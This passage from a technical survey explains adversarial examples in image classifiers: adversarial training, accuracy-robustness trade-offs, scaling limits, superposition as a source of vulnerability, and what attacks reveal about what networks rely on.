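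Later work has changed the assumptions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. With $m$ hidden units, the bound is of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to one logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the isoperimetry assumption for bounded inputs, but its bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ loses the factor of $d$ that made robustness require so many parameters. Peter keeps the full bound for inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided that the number of parameters, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Above that limit, which a network with $nd$ parameters far exceeds in high dimensions, the guarantee is weaker, and for some distributions it cannot be improved.

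### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the results. With their CIFAR-10 settings, and pixel values counted from 0 to 255, one training step goes as follows:

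1. The program takes a batch of training images and adds a random change of at most 8 to every value.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs seven steps of PGD, each of size 2, to raise the loss.
3. It computes the loss on the attacked images, using the original correct labels.
4. It takes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, as if the attacked images were ordinary data, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

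Each new batch needs a new attack because the last training step changed the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Step 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the perturbation is an exact maximum. At that maximum, no small permitted shift in the perturbation raises the loss further, to a first approximation, so only the direct effect of the weights matters. ReLU networks don't have a smooth loss and PGD doesn't find an exact maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in training.

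Adversarial training needs a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single FGSM steps at a large budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD. Very small MNIST networks learned to classify clean digits with ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. A larger network trained with PGD kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried at a budget of 0.3, while the same design with ordinary training fell to 6.4% under a single FGSM step. The researchers think a larger network is needed because the decision boundary has to bend more to avoid the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image than to avoid just the image.

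### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Robust training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where such a loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $q$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each an independent normal variable with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

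With 10,000 weak features and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of them all has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$. The average then gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The same attack hardly affects the strong feature, because a shift of 0.06 is small compared with the gap of 2 between its two values.

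No classifier can avoid the conflict. If its error on clean inputs is $e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{q}{1-q}\,e.$$

After the attack, a positive input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean negative input whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right gets the other wrong. Clean inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with a clean error of 1% gets at most a fifth of them wrong, so it gets at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs right. Those matching inputs make up 95% of attacked inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

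With ordinary training, a linear support vector machine reaches over 99% clean accuracy on this task but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes it rely only on the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy on both measures. In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full data sets. They also found that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

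### Whether real classes are far enough apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that photographs do not resemble this task. Yang and colleagues measured the $L_\infty$ distance between images of different classes and compared it with commonly used budgets. If the distance is more than twice the budget, no image can be within the budget of images from two different classes.

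| Data set | Closest pair of training images from different classes | Closest test image to a training image of another class | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate under any perturbation shorter than $r$. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. A perturbation shorter than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays correct.

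The proof is sound, but the measurements don't show that it applies to photographs, because almost any finite sample looks well separated in high dimensions. In a sample of 50,000 points from Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak features, two random points would nearly always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. The closest pair from opposite classes would therefore be more than 4 apart, while an attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although accuracy and robustness provably conflict on this task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the underlying distribution. The classifier in their proof is also defined using every possible image of each class, so its existence doesn't mean that anyone could learn it from 50,000 examples.

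Human vision is accurate, and such faint changes do not fool it. This is better evidence that the conflict is not inherent, at least for perturbations that leave an image's class clear to people.

Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that poor generalisation explains part of the loss in accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under attack, its accuracy was 43.5% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, did not improve this network's robust accuracy. But with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy about the same.

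### Larger data sets and the limits of scale

If a shortage of data causes much of the problem, training on more images should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on 500 million images, with seven synthetic images from image generators for every real one. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a record in 2024, and 93.68% on clean images. Both figures are well above the 45.8% and 87.3% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which means that much of the earlier loss in clean accuracy was not necessary for robustness. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey, which includes models up to 2024, is only slightly better, at 75.28%.

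If a generator learns only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, its synthetic images contain no information about the classes that the originals lacked. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learning method, including one that first trains a generator. Any gain in robustness from such synthetic images therefore means that adversarial training had not extracted all the useful information from the original images.

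Bartoldson and colleagues also worked out how robustness depends on scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with formulas that, for synthetic images of perfect quality, reduce to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, but $E$ remains.

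According to the fitted formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it and had seen too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point more than the earlier network, which had 267 million. This suggests that robustness doesn't depend mainly on having more parameters.

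The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The record network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of roughly a billion. A better training method or network design could also make the prediction obsolete.

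The predicted ceiling is close to human accuracy on the same attacked images, which the team estimated at about 90%. Many of these images no longer clearly show their original class. On the images that fooled the network, the three human judges were about 25% less accurate after the attack than before it, so the attack caused many of their mistakes. The human study was small, so the match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy could be a coincidence.

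## Features that share directions inside the network

Networks may also lack adversarial robustness because of how they store the properties they detect in an image. A layer may represent more properties than it has dimensions, in which case the directions that represent them have to overlap. An attacker can then make the network detect one property by adding small amounts of many others that overlap with it.

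### Features and interference

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the layer before. A list of $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property that the network keeps track of, such as "has wheels", corresponds to a direction in that space. Ilyas and colleagues used "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number, but here it means a property that the network represents as a direction. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activations are roughly

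$$h=\sum_i a_i v_i.$$

A later layer can read the strength of feature $j$ by projecting the activations onto its direction. If every direction has length 1, the result is

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference, the false signal from other features whose directions overlap with $v_j$. The interference is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but $d$ dimensions can contain only $d$ such directions. A layer is in superposition if it represents more than $d$ features along overlapping directions and the network can still recover each one approximately.

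This works because most features are absent from any given image, so only a few terms contribute to the interference. The network can remove the remaining interference by subtracting a fixed amount, called a negative bias, and then applying a ReLU. Compressed sensing theory guarantees recovery with high probability when the combination of features is random, but an attacker can choose the combination. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, raising each of those 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the first feature's reading.

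*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed that this interference causes adversarial examples. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of features and reconstruct them, then used the weights to calculate the best attack on each feature. Networks that stored more features per dimension were more vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis later reproduced this experiment and found a correlation of about 0.99.

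### Four classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to decide which of four classes has the most evidence, and its input is a list of the four amounts. It compresses them into two dimensions using the directions

$$v_1=(1,0),\quad v_2=(0,1),\quad v_3=(-1,0),\quad v_4=(0,-1),$$

which form the corners of a square. The score of each class is the projection onto its own direction, so the score of class 1 is the first amount minus the third.

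To turn class 1 into class 2, an attacker has to raise the margin $(v_2-v_1)\cdot h$. Each unit added to input $i$ changes this margin by $v_i\cdot(v_2-v_1)$, which is $-1$, $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$ for the four inputs. With an $L_2$ budget of 1, the best perturbation is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which raises the margin by 2. It also raises class 3 and lowers class 4, although neither class is part of the attacker's goal. If all four directions were at right angles, the last two inputs would not affect the margin, and the attacker could gain at most 1.41, by lowering the first input and raising the second by 0.71 each.

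For an input with the amounts 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the compressed network gives class 1 a score of 0.6 and class 2 a score of 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.24 changes the amounts to 0.68, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.08, and the two scores to 0.36 and 0.44. The network's answer is now class 2, although the input still contains the most evidence for class 1. If the network had four dimensions and its feature directions were at right angles, each score would equal its amount, so an attacker could not change the network's answer without also changing the right answer.

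If $k$ directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, the gain is $\sqrt{k/m}$ times the distance between the two class directions. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the multiplier is about 2.2. This is modest for a single layer, but Gorton and Lewis point out that interference in one layer becomes part of the input to the next, where an attacker can exploit overlaps again.

### Changing superposition and robustness in toy models

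In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis used toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues to test cause and effect in both directions. Each network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^\top x+b).$$

Training minimises the average squared error of the reconstruction. Superposition cannot be set directly, but it increases when each feature is absent more often, because features that rarely occur together can share directions at little cost. Gorton and Lewis measured it as the number of features per dimension,

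$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{20},$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of all the squared weights. A stored feature has a weight vector of length about 1, so this sum roughly counts the stored features.

They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked each network with a single gradient step, using an $L_2$ budget of 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the square above. This is probably because each feature then interferes only with its opposite, and the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it.

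For the reverse test, they adversarially trained networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. These networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally sparse data. In the pair they examined closely, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust network as in the ordinary one. Attacks on the ordinary network activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust network activated only about as many as clean inputs did.

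These experiments are the best evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other, but they don't isolate the effect of overlap between directions. Both measures of superposition also depend on the size of the weights. Shrinking every weight by 30% would halve both measures and make the output less sensitive to any perturbation, without changing the angles between directions. Changing how often features are present also changes the test inputs, although Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide some of the effect. The robust networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters too.

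### Evidence from ResNet18

Nobody has a list of the true features of a photograph classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to represent and they are harder to tell apart.

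Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four stages of several ResNet18 networks, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet with $L_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether they could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. Gorton and Lewis concluded that adversarial training had reduced superposition, and said they could not think of any other change that would lower the error.

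Another possible explanation is that robust networks represent less. Adversarial training discourages a network from using faint patterns, and activations that vary in fewer ways are easier to rebuild from 32 features, even if the directions overlap as much as before. Gorton and Lewis also could not test the reverse, because they had no way to reduce superposition in a real network and see whether it became more robust.

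They also counted the active features in clean and attacked images. At the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, but FGSM raised it only to 128. These figures include a September 2025 correction to a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference. The PGD result is consistent with attacks working through interference, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need many features to describe any unusual activations.

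Stevinson and colleagues tested whether autoencoders preserve attacks on a version of CLIP. They replaced one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network on it. Accuracy on images that had fooled the network rose from 0% to between 1% and 2% for earlier layers and to 11% for the last layer they tested. Most of the attack therefore survives in the features that autoencoders find.

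### Predicting attacks from overlapping directions

Stevinson and colleagues (2026) worked with a classification task in which they could recompute the correct answer after every attack. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions with a matrix $W_e$, then computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c\cdot h$. They proved that, for an $L_2$ budget, the perturbation that most increases the margin of class $t$ over class $s$ is proportional to

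$$W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The attack on the square is an example of a general result. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $\delta\cdot W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of a given length increases the margin most when it points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$.

They compared this prediction with the perturbations that PGD found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored 0.00. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin. An attack that follows gradients should find something close to it whether or not the class directions overlap.

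A more informative test was to remove the compression by giving the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any of the budgets tested. With two dimensions and a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone does not explain this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions still had 87.2% robust accuracy.

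The theory also predicts when attacks transfer. Rotating the whole arrangement of directions inside a network leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the best attack on the inputs stays the same too. Networks that learn different angles need different attacks. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles through the training data:

| Which classes tend to have evidence at the same time | Similarity of the learned angles, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
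|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 0.18 | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Neighbours around a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Features that often occur together interfere more often, so training favours arrangements that prevent this interference. The ring allows few such arrangements. This could explain why the transfer of attacks between image classifiers varies so much, if the data constrains their features to different degrees.

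### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of all the others. They then used the gradient of each class score with respect to the pixels to measure how strongly the actual perturbation pushed the image towards each class.

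In one attack that made the network label a truck as a car, the perturbation also pushed the image towards "ship" and away from "horse", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between prediction and measurement leaves out the original and target classes, which would make it look stronger than it is. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes, it fell steeply as the layer got wider:

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, budget 2/255 |
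|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

A network designed for CIFAR-10 usually has hundreds of dimensions before its ten class scores, so the class directions don't have to overlap. In the last row, which is closest to that case, the overlaps barely predict the attack, but the network is almost as easy to fool as the others. Overlap between class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, but this experiment did not measure that.

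Accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues argue from this that attacks must exploit something more specific than a general lack of capacity. That may be true, but if the specific weakness were the overlap between class directions, removing most of the overlap should have improved accuracy under attack more.

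Their partial answer is that a network can act as if it had a narrow layer even when nobody has built one. They trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and varied the weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. With a weight decay of 0.1, 29 dimensions were enough to capture 95% of the variance in the activations, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.14. At 2.0, six dimensions were enough, and the correlation rose to 0.79. Strong regularisation can therefore bring the effect back, but they used 0.1 in their other experiments, so the effect is weak in their standard training.

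The case for overlap is stronger when a network has many classes. An ImageNet ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was still 0.34 when the layer had 100 dimensions.

Separately trained CIFAR-10 networks learned similar overlaps, which fits the idea that attacks transfer between networks because their features overlap in similar ways. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had directions that were close together. This pattern disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were evenly spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The shared arrangement seems to come from classes that are hard to tell apart,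 so it may explain less about transfer between very accurate networks.

### Clean neurons and overlapping features

The superposition account assumes that real networks store overlapping features. Much of the early evidence came from neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations. Many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things, such as a well-known one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation was that the network had more features than neurons, so some features had to share a neuron.

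In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet, the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon) with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. The famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and cars was detecting a V shape they share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

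Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves, or "poles", have one main role. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Lewis, a co-author of the 2025 paper on superposition, reports that most neurons in a related model have either a single role or one that clearly dominates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

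Others are sceptical. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, features can still overlap. In the square example, the two hidden neurons are the two coordinates. The first neuron's positive and negative poles represent classes 1 and 3, and the second neuron's poles represent classes 2 and 4. Each pole represents only one class, but interference still makes the network vulnerable. Conversely, two features in the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles and do not interfere, but both neurons respond to both features.

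In a transformer, the overlap may occur in the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that later layers read from. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how each neuron in the blocks called MLPs adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to this stream. In the language model Llama 3 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the model uses it to compute scores for over 128,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), so the tokens' directions have to overlap.

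Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that interference everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression more. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even a perfect list of features would not remove the interference, because the model would still have to write and read those features through a space with too few dimensions. The resulting connections can link features that never occur together in ordinary text.

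The number of neurons active at once also matters. If their output vectors overlap, interference can add up in more ways when more neurons are active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

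The neuron studies also mostly examine ordinary inputs, where superposition is supposed to cause little trouble. If a network mixes up concepts in 1% of sampled cases, that rate doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve by searching for unusual combinations of features.

Cammarata's new findings weaken one argument for the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis attribute the clearer neurons of adversarially trained networks to reduced superposition. But Cammarata got clear neurons by changing the architecture, without adversarial training, so clear neurons are not good evidence that a network has less interference. Attacking the original and improved versions of InceptionV1 with the same budget would test whether clearer neurons make a network more robust.

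## What an attack can show about a model and when it misleads

Attacking two versions of InceptionV1 to compare them would use an attack as a measuring instrument. Researchers often use attacks this way, to find out what a network has learned from its training data. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. An attack finds the change, within its budget, that affects the model's output most.
2. That change shows what the model relies on.
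3. If attacks on many inputs have a common pattern, the pattern is evidence about what the model learned.

The first step fails if the attack is weak. The second is the most doubtful, because a model can be very sensitive to something that rarely affects its ordinary decisions.

### Sensitivity and reliance

Suppose a classifier computes the score $x_1+10x_2$ from two independent measurements, which have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 in real data. The first measurement accounts for 99% of the variance in the score, so ordinary decisions depend almost entirely on it. But an attacker with a small $L_2$ budget moves the input along the gradient, $(1,10)$, which puts 99% of the perturbation's squared length into the second measurement. Anyone who used the perturbation to infer which measurement the classifier normally relies on would pick the wrong one.

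The budget also shapes the perturbation. If the gradient with respect to three pixel values is $(3,\ 1,\ 0.1)$, the best small $L_2$ perturbation changes the first value three times as much as the second and thirty times as much as the third. The best $L_\infty$ perturbation changes all three equally. An attacker who may change only one value changes the first. The model is the same in each case, so a perturbation spread evenly over the picture may result more from the $L_\infty$ budget than from the network.

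Researchers therefore need to test whether the patterns a real network is sensitive to are the same ones it relies on. They usually measure reliance by removing a pattern from the input and seeing how much accuracy falls.

### What the texture study tested

Some work on graph attacks supports the argument by citing *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), although that study's main experiments do not attack any network. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which explains one attack by mapping where it changes a graph, lists the study among its references.

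Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. That could have been because the networks had never seen such pictures, so the researchers made 1,280 more natural-looking images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks then chose one of 16 categories for each image. The shape bias is

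$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t},$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ counts those that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, another standard image network.

The researchers also retrained the ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. Its shape bias rose to 81%, and it classified distorted images more accurately for almost every kind of distortion they tried, although its training images included none of these distortions.

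These images differ from adversarial examples because the changes are large, nobody chose them to make a particular classifier fail, and a cat with elephant skin has no agreed correct label. The experimenters also picked the two cues in advance, while an attack's search isn't limited to preselected cues, so researchers must work out afterward what it exploited. The study supports the broader idea that deliberately altered inputs can reveal what a network uses, but it is not evidence that adversarial attacks do.

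Later work disputes even the conclusion about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

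| What the researchers did to the images | Accuracy kept by an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Smoothed away fine texture | 80% |
| Cut them into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces | 83% |
| Cut them into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces | 28% |

On the finely shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older network relied on local shape, such as the outlines of small parts, rather than texture.

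The comparison is slightly uneven because, by the paper's measurements, this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the finer shuffling removed more than 80% of the shape. Some of the 80% of accuracy that the network kept after smoothing could therefore come from the remaining texture. Still, a network that depended mainly on fine texture should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy when half of the texture disappeared.

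Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the conflict images are often hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose from all their usual classes, they identified the shape in 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias ratio also hides how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

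What a test shows about a network depends on how the test changes the image. Conflict images show which cue the network follows when two cues point to different classes, and removing a cue shows how much the network relies on it. An attack measures how small a change is enough to alter the network's answer.

### Gradients that people can read

An ordinary network's gradient looks like static when displayed as a picture. Tsipras and colleagues compared these pictures for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, only rescaling the gradients and clipping extreme values. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

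They then attacked both kinds of network with budgets far larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10, the $L_2$ budget was 4.7, about 15 times the training budget. The attacked images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like members of another class for adversarially trained ones. Blending one of these class-changing images with its original gave a fairly smooth transition from one animal to another. Because changes this large may also change the true class, the images are better understood as pictures of what the network responds to than as adversarial examples.

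In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph $x_1$ until its activations just before the class scores matched those of an unrelated photograph $x_2$. Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure to filter training images.

In an ordinary network, the result often still looked like $x_1$, although the network represented it almost exactly as it represented $x_2$. In an adversarially trained network, the result looked like $x_2$, even when the search started from random noise or when $x_2$ belonged to a class that was not in the training data. When the researchers limited how far $x_1$ could move, they could still match $x_2$'s activations in the ordinary network but not in the adversarially trained one.

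They also raised one activation at a time. In the robust network, raising a given activation produced the same recognisable feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs where the activation was highest. The match with the test photographs is the most useful result because it does not depend on the search. If the features were only a product of the method, there would be no reason to expect them in ordinary photographs.

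Readable gradients also appear in models made robust without adversarial training. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found them under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with a separate estimate of how to make an image more typical of real data. The gradients became more similar to this estimate as networks became more robust, but on small ImageNet images both the similarity and the accuracy fell when training for robustness went too far.

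The evidence that these gradients match human vision is thin. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that it comes mostly from researchers looking at pictures, and that a proper test would need human subjects. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) notes that there are countless ways to make an image look more like a given class. A gradient can therefore look sensible without matching how people recognise that class.

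The gradient of an ordinary network looks like static and that of a robust network looks like a clear picture, but both are accurate measurements of the networks they come from. Adversarial training changes what a network responds to, so the robust network's gradient can't show what the ordinary network was using. The experiments do show that attack results reflect real differences between networks, including some that a test of clean accuracy would miss.

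### One perturbation for many images

Attacks would reveal little about the network as a whole if each one depended on the details of a single photograph. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looked for one perturbation that would work on most images. The procedure goes through a set of photographs one at a time. If the current perturbation fails to change a photograph's label, the procedure adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then scales or clips the total to keep it within a size limit.

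Perturbations computed from 10,000 training photographs, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of ImageNet's validation images, depending on the network. A perturbation made for one network, VGG-19, also changed the labels of more than half the images in each of five others. Most of the altered images received one of a few labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy unusually large regions of image space, which fits later measurements of perceptual manifolds.

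Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, traced universal perturbations to the shape of the decision boundary. They found directions in image space along which the boundary curves towards most images, and proved that small universal perturbations exist when many images share such directions.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, asked whether networks also use these directions to classify ordinary images. For each class, they used the DeepFool attack to move images of other classes to the edge of that class, measured how sharply the boundary curved there in every direction, and averaged the results over many images. In one CIFAR-10 network, one of the directions in which the "frog" boundary curved most was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding this pattern to an image of a deer,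 or to almost any other image, made the network classify it as a frog.

They then kept only the part of each test image that lay along the most curved directions. A fairly small number of these directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations all concentrated on the most curved directions. When the researchers restricted DeepFool to directions that mattered little for classification, it needed much larger perturbations.

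This is the best evidence for the second step of the argument. In the networks that Jetley and colleagues tested, the attacks mostly exploited directions that the networks also relied on for accuracy, so blocking the response to those directions would make the networks less accurate. This need not be true of every network, since the example with two measurements shows that a network could be most sensitive to something it hardly uses.

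Small perturbations also became effective at about the point where the kept directions were enough for a person to recognise the object. The fragile directions therefore include content people can see, which complicates the idea that attacks work through invisible patterns. The network uses this content differently from people, since a class score often rises or falls steadily along one direction, almost regardless of the rest of the picture.

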